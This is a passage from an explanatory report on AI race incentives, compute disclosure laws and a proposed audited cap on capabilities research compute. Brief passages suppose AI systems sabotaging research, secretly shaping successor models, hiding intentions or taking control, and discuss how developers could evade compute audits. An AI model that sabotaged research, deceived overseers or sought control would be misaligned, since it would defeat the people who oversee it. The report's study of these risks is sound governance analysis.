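A firm that secretly races gains 0.5 a year from its own progress and loses 0.15 from its slower rival's. After the discount of 0.3 and the danger of 0.15, the value of its profits shrinks by only 0.1 a year. Once the rival notices and races too, the value shrinks by 0.25 a year, so everything from then on is worth 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 times the profit at that moment. Adding the two periods gives

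B(L) = 10 × (1 − exp(−0.1 × L)) + 4 × exp(−0.1 × L) = 10 − 6 × exp(−0.1 × L)

If the rival noticed at once, breaking the pace would be worth 4, less than the 5 from keeping to it. If the rival took three years to notice, breaking it would be worth about 5.6. The two choices are worth the same at a lag of L* = 10 × ln(1.2), or about 1.8 years. After that long, the firm that broke the pace has a lead worth 11 months of full-speed progress, and the rival can't close it because both firms then race at the same speed.

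With the other numbers unchanged, the longest lag at which pacing can hold depends on the danger:

| Yearly rate of disaster | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | None |
| 11% | 4 months |
| 15% | 22 months |
| 20% | 4.6 years |
| 25% or more | Any |

At low danger, firms gain so much from racing that no amount of disclosure would make them pace. At high danger, a firm has reason to keep to the safe speed however long its rival can hide. Disclosure affects the outcome only between these levels, where L* sets the limit. Fudenberg and Koh's general formulas for the boundaries are (1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α, which give 10 and 25 percent here.

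Disclosure can matter only within a narrow range of danger. If developers hid their models for six months, pacing could already hold whenever the danger was above about 11.5 percent. Removing the lag would extend this only to dangers between 10 and 11.5 percent. But disclosure matters more when everything moves faster. If the discount rate, the danger and the effects of progress on profits were all four times as high, the 22 months in the table would shrink to five and a half months.

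Joint racing remains a stable outcome at any lag and any level of danger. If one of two equal firms races regardless, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because its rival alone determines how advanced AI becomes. The earlier finding that high danger rules out racing uses a stricter test of stability, which also considers what firms would do if one were ahead. Prompt disclosure makes pacing possible, but each firm still has to expect the other to pace too.

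Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an "embedded evaluator", an outside organization working inside a developer, could shorten the lag by reporting on AI models before their release. Their example is METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Their theoretical model assumes that an unreleased AI model creates neither profit nor danger. In practice it can create both, since a developer can use it to speed up its own research, and the OpenAI model behind an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 was only in internal use. Earlier warning could therefore be more valuable than their theory implies.

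### When faster news makes firms wait

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that each advance at full speed until they stop for good. Only further development creates danger. When one firm stops, the other learns of it after a random delay.

If two firms could each see immediately when the other stopped, neither would go beyond a certain point. Past that point, the danger of continuing outweighs what a firm would gain, even if its rival stood still. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops there, the other will stop too.

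This reasoning can fail if news travels slowly. Suppose the two firms in the last example face a danger of 60 percent a year, so that each would rather stop if the other did. If both race forever, each expects 1.4 times its current yearly profit. Stopping first is worth 3.3 times that profit if the rival notices at once, about 2 times if it takes a year on average, and 1.2 times if it takes five years. If the average delay exceeds about 2.7 years, a firm does better to keep racing against a rival that won't stop until it learns that the firm has stopped. Both can then race until disaster strikes, which takes 20 months on average. Even a slow reporting system would be enough in this example, because the news only has to arrive within a few years.

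When firms get news about their rivals faster, every race ends, but each firm would prefer to stop second because it can then keep advancing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. Firms may therefore go somewhat too far, though halving the average delay in the news roughly halves the expected overshoot.

Firms may also suspect that a rival would never stop, whatever the danger. If they trust each other too little, both race until disaster strikes. If they trust each other a lot, two reasonable firms almost certainly stop. With trust in between, they might stop immediately or never stop.

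At this middle level of trust, a small improvement in information can make things worse, even if a larger one would help. When news is slow, waiting for confirmation that a rival has stopped means running a long risk, so a firm may as well stop without waiting. Somewhat faster news makes waiting less risky, and each firm may then carry on until it sees the other stop. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when news is fast enough that the rival will soon follow. A government that replaced yearly reports with quarterly ones could therefore make an early stop less likely, though a move to weekly reports might help. Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate where real developers fall.

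### Compute is only a clue

In all these models, firms learn about each other's capability or progress, and a compute report would reveal neither directly. A developer with better methods can get more from the same chips, and its compute use may rise only because it has more customers. Compute figures could still give earlier warning than a new release, because developers must use the chips before they have a finished model.

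The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* receive late but accurate information. At intermediate danger, each keeps the other in line by threatening to race forever if it sees the other break the pace. Developers relying on compute figures could carry out this threat by mistake. Suppose a developer's reported use rises from 300,000 to 500,000 chips in a week. A breakdown showing that the extra chips are serving customers may reassure rivals. Without one, a regulator may be alarmed, and a rival may start a larger training run of its own in case the developer has already begun one. To avoid such mistakes, developers would need a more forgiving response, such as an inspection before anyone speeds up, but this would give a cheating developer more time.

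More precise figures would also show developers how close they are to one another. Outside estimates for the end of 2025 are too imprecise to show whether Google DeepMind or OpenAI had more compute. An exact count might reveal a wide gap and calm both companies, or it might reveal a tie, which in a decisive race would tempt both to cut back on safety.

A disclosure rule could avoid some of this danger by keeping the size of the gap private. To keep up the pace, a firm needs to know only whether its rival has sped up. An auditor could confirm that a developer had kept to an agreed limit without publishing how many chips the developer has. The audited allocation reports that Larsen and Dean propose could work this way if they showed only the percentage of compute going to each use.

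### Proposals for more openness

One proposal would have every leading developer publish its total compute use each day, with audited figures for training and for serving customers. The figures would include chips rented through intermediaries, and executives who lied about them could face criminal penalties. Public companies already report their cash flow, and compute is easier to define than risk. If a developer suddenly put far more chips into research, its rivals and the public could raise the alarm.

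The strongest objection to daily compute figures rests on the same belief as the argument for them, that the first developer to reach AGI will gain a huge and permanent advantage. If a small lead decides everything, the race is highly decisive, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find public information most dangerous in such races. Figures suggesting that a rival may be about to win give every other developer a reason to skip its tests and catch up.

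A second proposal, internal model transparency, would require a developer that starts using a new model internally to offer it to researchers at rival companies. Suppose one company has the best coding model and another has the best scientific data. Today, the first can use its coding model to build a better scientific model than the second can. If both had the coding model, the second could combine it with its own data and build the better scientific model. A developer would then gain less from automating its own research, and might leave others to pay for that work. Outside researchers could also look for dangers the developer had missed.

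The main objection to internal model transparency is that it would help laggards catch up. Transparency would probably speed up AI overall in the short term, and a slowdown is harder to arrange among many strong developers than among a few. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, a smaller lead directly reduces safety. If access to the leader's models cut its lead from 0.5 to 0.2 at an enmity of 1, the leader's safety would fall from 50 to 20 percent. To keep safety at 50 percent, sharing would have to lower enmity to 0.4 by making it matter less who wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, gives another reason to worry about laggards catching up. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

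The rule would also be hard to enforce. A developer could offer rivals a weakened version of its model or charge a price that nobody would pay. The developer would still want better coding models because customers pay for them.

AI Futures Project would go further and have developers publish every improvement in their methods immediately. No developer could then get ahead by using methods its rivals lacked, though it could still do so with more chips or better data. The strongest objection is that publication can't be undone. A developer can withdraw access to a model, but a published method stays available to companies and governments that have agreed to no limits. Better methods would also let them do more with the chips they have, which would weaken any cap on compute.

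A leader can also help laggards deliberately, in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between leader and laggard. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons receive civilian nuclear technology. Under internal model transparency, laggards only have to provide access to their own models. But AI Futures Project would combine publication with an international agreement on data centers and training, so countries would also have to accept limits.

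## What must developers disclose about training runs today?

Developers that offer large AI models in the European Union must tell regulators how much compute each model takes, often before training begins, but their rivals don't see the figure. California and New York use compute to decide which developers their laws cover, but don't require them to report the amount. The table compares these rules with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

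| Rule | Trigger | What developers disclose | When | Who sees it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Estimated training compute and the method of estimating it | Within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that the model will cross it | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | Safety policies, a report on each new model, serious incidents | At release; incidents within 15 days | The public; incident reports go to the state | $1 million per violation |
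| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Much the same as in California, plus a statement of ownership | At release; incidents within 72 hours; ownership every two years | The public; incident reports go to the state | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Executive Order 14110 (history) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training activities, control of the finished model, safety test results | Continuously | US government | None set in the order |

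### The European notice

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

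A developer must estimate a model's total compute before the main pre-training run starts, since it has already planned the run and allocated chips by then. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notice states the amount to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the developer estimated it. The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must still track its actual compute use during and after training in case the total crosses the threshold.

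The Commission can therefore learn of a large model months before anyone outside the developer sees it. But each notice covers only one model and leaves out how many chips the developer has in total and how it divides them among research, safety and customers.

Developers of smaller general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation that covers computing resources and energy use. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it is above 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers show this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, when it asks. Companies that build products on a model receive separate documents about its abilities, its limits and how to integrate it. The public gets a summary of the training data. The FAQ lists computing resources only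 in the documentation for authorities.

Article 52 of the Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A rival could usually conclude from such a list that a model had passed 10^25 FLOP, but would learn little about who was ahead, because Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 50 times that amount to train Grok 4.

The Act's rules may not cover models that a developer uses only internally. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Commission does apply the rules to internal use that is essential to a product or service for others. But a developer could still argue that they don't cover a model used only to speed up its own research, even though that model might affect the AI race more than anything the developer sells.

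The duty to notify began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't punish anyone for ignoring it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) explains that developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their extra duties.

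The Commission largely has to trust the figures it receives. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from November by three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. Until it does, publishing the notices would give rivals unaudited numbers.

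### American laws that use compute as a filter

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*.

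New York followed with a similar law, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties.

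When a developer releases such a model, it must publish the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role. These rules don't require disclosure of training compute, the number of chips or the length of the run. Developers may redact trade secrets but must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows.

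Large developers will have to send New York a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries come closer to advance warning than release reports do because they can cover models that rivals don't know about. But they don't cover compute, and New York exempts them from its public records law.

A large developer must also file a disclosure statement naming the company, its main owners and its contacts. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The statement must include any information the responsible state office requires, so the office might be able to ask for compute figures without a new law.

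The penalties in New York are small for companies of this size. $1 million would rent 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips for less than an hour and a half at late November 2026 prices. In Europe, a developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion would risk a penalty of up to $600 million.

#### The federal order and the choice of secrecy

Executive Order 14110 went further than the state laws on compute. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), the main things that developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report were their training activities, who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. The order also required companies with very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing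 power. The US government could therefore have learned about a developer's capacity as well as its individual runs.

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers disclose the compute, design and data behind current and planned training runs only to governments, not to rivals. Developers would exchange information about dangerous capabilities, accidents and safeguards, and only those that contributed would receive any. Some of the co-authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from keeping its training plans private, but competitors could also misuse such details to catch up. Kolt and colleagues admit that the two kinds of information overlap, since some safeguards also make a model more capable.

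Under China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, companies must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a service that could sway opinion. This duty doesn't depend on the size of the training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions discussions in Chinese policy circles that may point toward a compute threshold.

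### What rivals can work out without the law

A developer can already learn roughly how large its rivals are from company statements, stock market filings and Epoch AI's estimates, but it can rarely learn what they are doing now. Infobae's figures for GPT-6 Astra, for example, allow only a rough estimate of its training compute. If OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, the total still depends on the chips' speed and utilization. With chips as fast as Nvidia's H800 and utilization of 15 to 35 percent, the run took between 1.2 and 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. With chips two and a half times as fast, it took between 2.9 and 9 × 10^26. A rival can be fairly sure that the run passed every threshold in the table, but can't tell whether it took more compute than Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

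A European notice would narrow this range considerably. If it gave 3 × 10^26 with the permitted error of 30 percent, the true figure would lie between 2.1 and 3.9 × 10^26. The notice would also arrive much earlier. If a developer filed it at the start of a four-month run, then tested the model for two months before release, the Commission would know about the model six months before customers did. This early notice could affect whether firms like those in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep to a safe pace, but only if the other firm learned of it too. In a close and decisive race of the kind Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, the same information could increase the danger.

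No rule in the table requires developers to report regularly, to regulators or to rivals, how they divide their chips among different uses. Proposals for audited allocation reports are meant to fill this gap. A developer could move 200,000 chips from serving customers to running experiments without having to notify anyone, as long as no single model crossed a new threshold.

### What counts as training compute?

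A threshold is only as firm as the method of counting. The Commission lets developers choose between two ways of estimating a run. They can work it out from chip-hours, peak speed and utilization or, for the usual kind of language model, use a shortcut:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes during training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

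Deciding which work to include is harder. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, but it makes several exceptions. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would allow fewer exceptions because they expect developers to move work into whatever category is exempt.

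| Activity | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Private synthetic data, including samples thrown away | Count | Count |
| Synthetic data that is public | Leave out | Leave out if others made it, but consider counting the developer's own recent releases |
| Training a teacher model whose knowledge passes to the new one | Leave out | Count, unless the teacher was openly available from someone else |
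| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Leave out | Count if they were part of developing the model; basic research is a gray area |
| Safety testing | Leave out | Leave out if it doesn't also improve the model |

#### A model on both sides of the line

Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model also has a larger teacher model for internal use, which took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The developer uses the teacher to generate training samples for the new model and keeps one in ten. Generating all the samples, including the discarded ones, takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

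| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The training run alone | 7.2 × 10^24 | No |
| The run and the samples it kept | 7.6 × 10^24 | No |
| The run and all the samples, as the Commission requires | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The run, all the samples and the teacher's training, as Casper and colleagues recommend | 2.0 × 10^25 | Yes |

The discarded samples are enough to put the model over the European threshold. The Commission counts them because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones. But if the developer put the synthetic data on a public website, the Commission's total would drop to 7.2 × 10^24, below the threshold. Casper and colleagues suggest closing such loopholes by counting anything the same developer released within, for example, the six months before the project began.

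The state laws are less detailed. New York's law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". It doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models, so a developer near 10^26 operations would have more room to choose a favorable method of counting compute.

Casper and colleagues use the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to show what a narrow count can leave out. Its developer, DeepSeek, reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek had used to improve V3. A rival that treated the figure as the full cost would have overestimated how much DeepSeek got from each dollar.

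If all of a teacher model's compute counts toward its student's total, a small phone model that learned from one of the world's largest models would cross the threshold even if it could do little harm. The Commission's exception avoids this but lets a strong model report a low compute total.

Both approaches exempt safety tests because, if testing counted, a developer just below a threshold could stay there by testing less. Casper and colleagues would require developers to justify each exemption in an itemized report that outsiders could audit. They would also add a separate threshold for cost, since a developer can lower its compute by paying people to write training data instead of generating it with machines.

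Final training runs can be a small part of a developer's research spending, so even a careful compute count for each model would miss much of what the developer does to get ahead. A model's total under the European rules would include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but not the compute used for exploratory experiments, even when they led to methods that improved the next model.

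### Have the rules changed what developers do?

The leading developers can't compete at the frontier and stay below 10^25 FLOP, so it is mainly the companies trailing them that are tempted to stay under thresholds. Some governments evidently thought the EU threshold mattered to those companies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pushing to raise it so that local firms would face less of a burden.

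By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Many companies were therefore not limiting training compute to avoid the duties, though others may have been. An unusual number of models just below the threshold would be a sign of avoidance. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this, because their estimates are often too rough to show which side of the threshold a model is on, and a developer can change its own total by changing how it makes its training data.

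The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, which weakens the incentive to stay there. But in February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had given low priority to the criteria for these designations. Developers above the threshold can also argue that their model isn't among the most advanced. That argument gets easier as other models improve, because the Commission compares the model with the leading models at the time and considers how far it exceeds the threshold.

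Voluntary disclosure seems to have declined. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score developers on what they publish, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some questions and added companies between editions, so those changes may explain part of the drop. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

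A legal duty without penalties didn't produce full disclosure either. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the recipients of the AI Office's first requests included more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data. The duty had applied to new models for a year by then, although older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

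It is too early to tell whether any of these rules has reduced the pressure to cut back on safety. Kolt and colleagues predicted that mandatory reporting of safety tests could deter developers from sacrificing safety for speed. But the federal order lasted less than 15 months, Europe's fines became possible only in August 2026, and New York's law hasn't taken effect. Developers also changed their safety practices after the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in 2026, so the effect of a reporting duty would be hard to isolate. None of the rules shows developers each other's compute, so experience with them can't settle whether seeing those figures would reduce the pressure to race.

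## How would audited disclosure and a cap on research compute work?

In November 2026, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published a plan for two measures that current law lacks. The first is a regular, audited account of how each developer uses its chips, which they call a verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). The second would limit capabilities research to 15 percent of a developer's compute, starting in January 2027. The plan appears to be the most detailed of its kind, though Larsen and Dean released it quickly and say they aren't very confident in any single part of it.

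### From the chips to a published figure

A developer would first log every job that runs on its chips, recording who started it, what kind of chip it used and for how long. For research, the log would also identify the code and data, and link to any other jobs or AI agents the job started, so that an auditor could trace a chain of automated work back to its purpose. For customer requests, it would record the model, the amount of text processed and whether the developer later trains on that text. Some customers don't allow a developer to keep their conversations, so an auditor could see how much computing those customers used but couldn't read the conversations to check what it was for.

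The developer then converts its chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion rate can decide whether a developer meets a cap. Suppose a developer has 900,000 older chips and 100,000 newer ones, and uses all the newer ones for capabilities research. If a newer chip counts as 1.5 older ones, research takes 14 percent of the total, which is within a 15 percent cap. If it counts as two, research takes 18 percent, which exceeds the cap. Both rates could be defensible, because a newer chip's advantage depends on the task. Larsen and Dean would have developers publish their rates, which would let outsiders spot a rate chosen to meet the cap.

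Next, AI systems and staff sort the jobs by purpose. Any work that makes models even slightly more capable counts as capabilities research, including work that also improves safety.

The result is a short table. Larsen and Dean give two invented examples, neither of which describes a real company:

| Use of compute | Before reallocation | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
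| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that monitor for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to 98 and 99 percent. The remaining 2 and 1 percent appear to be customer use that the developer later trains on. Larsen and Dean add this to capabilities research, for totals of 66 and 20 percent, so both developers would exceed a 15 percent cap.

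Anthropic has already published a similar but much less detailed disclosure. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reports that the company's IPO prospectus breaks down its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Most of the money went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers. The figures are shares of spending and don't separate capabilities research from other research.

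Under VCAD, each developer would publish its table at regular intervals, perhaps every two weeks. Larsen and Dean would also have each developer explain its methods, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The developer would also describe perhaps 30 projects that aren't capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

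A sample that small can still reveal large-scale mislabeling. If a tenth of the compute labeled as other work went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabeled project 96 percent of the time. If only 2 percent were mislabeled, a single report would include one about 45 percent of the time, but six months of reports would almost certainly include several. This works only if the descriptions are honest and detailed enough for a reader to recognize a mislabeled project.

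### How much error could an audit leave?

Lifland explains that an independent auditor has to check both that the chips it can see are doing what the developer reports and that the developer isn't using other chips elsewhere. A perfect record of a million chips would be of little use if the developer secretly rented another 200,000.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what inspectors can verify now or in the near future. Larsen and Dean, however, argue that their basic method isn't reliable enough to enforce a slowdown, because a cap would give developers a strong reason to cheat. The main weaknesses are misclassified work and compute outside the audit. They think auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6 percent, even if developers tried hard to mislead them. That figure is a design estimate,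 since nobody has yet tested the system on a developer that was trying to cheat.

An error of 6 percent matters more when the cap is low. If the error is 6 percent of a developer's total compute, a developer that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research, under a 15 percent cap, could be using 21 percent, or 40 percent more than the cap allows. A developer limited to 5 percent could use more than twice its limit without detection. The same error would matter much less for a developer using 64 percent.

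### Where does the estimate of a year's delay come from?

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would cause a one-year delay in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. The estimate depends on how much the cap cuts research, how quickly the developer's total compute grows and how much each lost unit of research compute slows progress.

The first two factors alone give a similar answer. Lowering capabilities research from 66 to 15 percent of compute leaves a developer with a little under a quarter of the research compute it would otherwise have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity could grow about fourfold in 2026. At that rate, a capped developer's research compute would stay 13 months behind where it would otherwise be. If total compute grew only 2.5 times a year,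 the gap would be 19 months.

Capabilities would fall behind gradually, rather than by 13 months at once, because the developer would keep everything it had learned before the cap. In Gan's model of the takeoff, cutting research from 66 to 15 percent of compute lengthens the takeoff from about 16.5 to 25.4 months. The delay is about nine months rather than 13 because the takeoff ends before the full delay has built up. Gan took the length of the takeoff from an AI Futures Project example, so this isn't an independent check, but it shows that a delay of a year is reasonable under the group's own assumptions. An audit error of 6 percentage points would reduce the 13-month gap in research compute to about ten months.

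The delay would also be shorter if developers got more from each experiment. A developer with less compute has more reason to choose its experiments carefully, and its researchers could still think about which ideas to try.

Larsen and Dean believe that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. Their starting date reflects how soon they think the danger could come. In *AI #194*, the AI commentator Zvi writes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, now puts the intelligence explosion in 2027 in his baseline scenario. Zvi thinks many people have moved their forecasts too far forward in response to the same evidence, a report on how much AI is speeding up AI research.

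### Why limit research and not just training runs?

If developers only postponed their training runs, their researchers could keep improving the methods. Lifland warns that this would create an overhang of unused methods, which China could steal or which could spread in other ways. A limit on research compute also slows the discovery of methods, because researchers need to run experiments to learn which ideas work.

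Most of the cut would probably fall on experiments. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. If the same share held for a developer that used 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research, final runs would use 6.4 percent of its total compute and the rest of that research would use 57.6 percent. Under a 15 percent cap, the developer could carry out the same final runs and have 8.6 percent left for the other research, which would cut the compute for that research by 85 percent.

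The cap therefore wouldn't immediately prevent larger models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that developers whose total compute grows more slowly could keep expanding their training runs at the usual rate for another year or two by giving training a larger share. This would leave them less compute for finding better methods. A capped developer could do the same and release an impressive model early in the slowdown, but its later models would be weaker as a result.

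### The alternatives from August

Three months earlier, AI Futures Project published a list of ways to slow American AI development. Its staff had worked out the list in less than a week. The simplest option is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making developers use all their compute to serve outside customers. Three other options would allow some research to continue. One sets minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, another restricts the use of new models in AI research, and the last limits the risk that a developer may create.

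Here is how two of them compare with the later proposal:

| Rule | Compute left for capabilities research | What auditors have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on capabilities research | 15% | The purpose of each job |
| At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety work | 5% or less | Who the customers are, and whether the safety work is public |
| Nine-month wait before a new model may help with AI research | No limit | Which models are doing research |

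Under the minimum shares, a developer would have to publish all code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions, so auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really about safety. If the developer used this compute to improve its models, its rivals would get the improvement too, and outsiders could see what it had done. The safety minimum would be much weaker without the minimum for customers, because developers could take the compute from customers and even increase capabilities research, as racing developers do in Gan's model.

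The example figures leave almost no slack. A developer with 7 percent of its chips idle, as in Larsen and Dean's table, couldn't use 95 percent for customers and safety unless the regulator excluded idle chips from the total. The regulator would also have to decide how to classify the safeguards that monitor customers' use. AI Futures Project suggests adjusting the minimums as the government measures how quickly AI capabilities are advancing.

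The nine-month wait limits which models can help with research. A model that finished training in January couldn't help develop other models until October. This would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next, and delay when a model might be able to sabotage research or secretly shape its successor. But a developer could still use all its chips for research with older models, and a very capable older model might do nearly as well as a new one.

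A commenter on AI Futures Project's post objected that capabilities would build up during the wait without real-world evidence about whether the new models behaved as intended. The commenter also thought it would be hard to define when training ends, since developers can keep modifying a model after its main run. Lifland adds that auditors would need the same access to compute as under a research cap. They would have to make sure that no research job used a restricted model and that the developer wasn't getting the same help from a rival's model.

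AI Futures Project considers a limit on risk the best option in principle. For example, a government could require each developer to keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below 1 percent a month, as judged by independent assessors. Developers could then move faster when they had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose a safer method even if it used ten times as much compute. But 1 percent a month comes to about 11 percent a year, and assessors cannot reliably measure such small differences in risk. Auditors can measure a share of compute, although it is a cruder target.

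### Can auditors tell capabilities research from safety research?

Larsen and Dean argue that the exact boundary of their broad definition matters little as long as a developer can't make large gains in capability with work outside the cap. Auditors would only have to decide whether a project would improve the developer's models, not whether it was mainly about safety.

The drawback of a broad definition is that some valuable safety work would have to compete for the 15 percent. If a developer put 5 percent of its compute into making models follow instructions more reliably, for example, it would have only 10 percent left for other work that made its models more capable. Competitive pressure would give it a reason to keep the projects that most improved its product and drop the others. Casper and colleagues argue that rules for counting compute should avoid discouraging developers from reducing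 risks, but a broad definition could discourage them.

Research with little commercial value would do better. For instance, checking whether a model hides its intentions may not help anyone sell a product, so this work would fall outside the cap and could use some of the chips that the cap frees. Dafoe expects competition to reduce this kind of safety work most. A share cap would therefore probably help the most neglected safety research but hinder research that serves both safety and commercial purposes.

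A narrower definition would protect the mixed research but give developers more room to relabel their work. AI Futures Project's publication rule avoids this trade-off, but it needs exceptions because some safety findings could help attackers get around a model's safeguards. Auditors would have to decide which findings really needed to stay secret.

### Would serving customers pay for the next round?

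Much of the compute that a cap moves out of research would go to serving customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers' share of the developer's compute rises from 19 to 51 percent. Each chip that serves customers would then have to earn only about twice its cost, rather than more than five times, to pay for all the developer's chips. A capped developer could therefore find it easier to buy more chips, and 15 percent of the new ones could go to capabilities research.

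Larger revenues are unlikely to offset the cap quickly. A developer that cut capabilities research from 66 to 15 percent of its compute would need 4.4 times as much total compute to restore the lost research compute. If its compute normally grows fourfold a year, making up the loss within a year would require almost eighteenfold growth, which chip factories couldn't supply to the whole industry. Prices for AI services might also fall, since developers would all have more computing to sell at once.

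In the example, a developer uses 66 of every 100 chips it buys for research if there is no cap. Under the cap, it can use only 15 for research and has to find customers or other permitted uses for the other 85.

Customers provide data as well as money, and in *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026), Morningstar expects both to strengthen the leading developers. It reports that Anthropic made an operating profit in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Larsen and Dean count customer use as capabilities work if the developer trains on the data, directly or after rewriting it. But staff can also learn from complaints, popular features and failed tasks, and a record of chip use wouldn't measure the value of those lessons.

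A developer can use the same chips to run the same model for a customer or to create training data for the model's successor. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of using more compute to run models depend heavily on which of these two purposes it serves. VCAD counts the compute differently in each case, so auditors need a reliable record of where a model's output goes.

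### Who would audit, and what would happen to a developer that lied?

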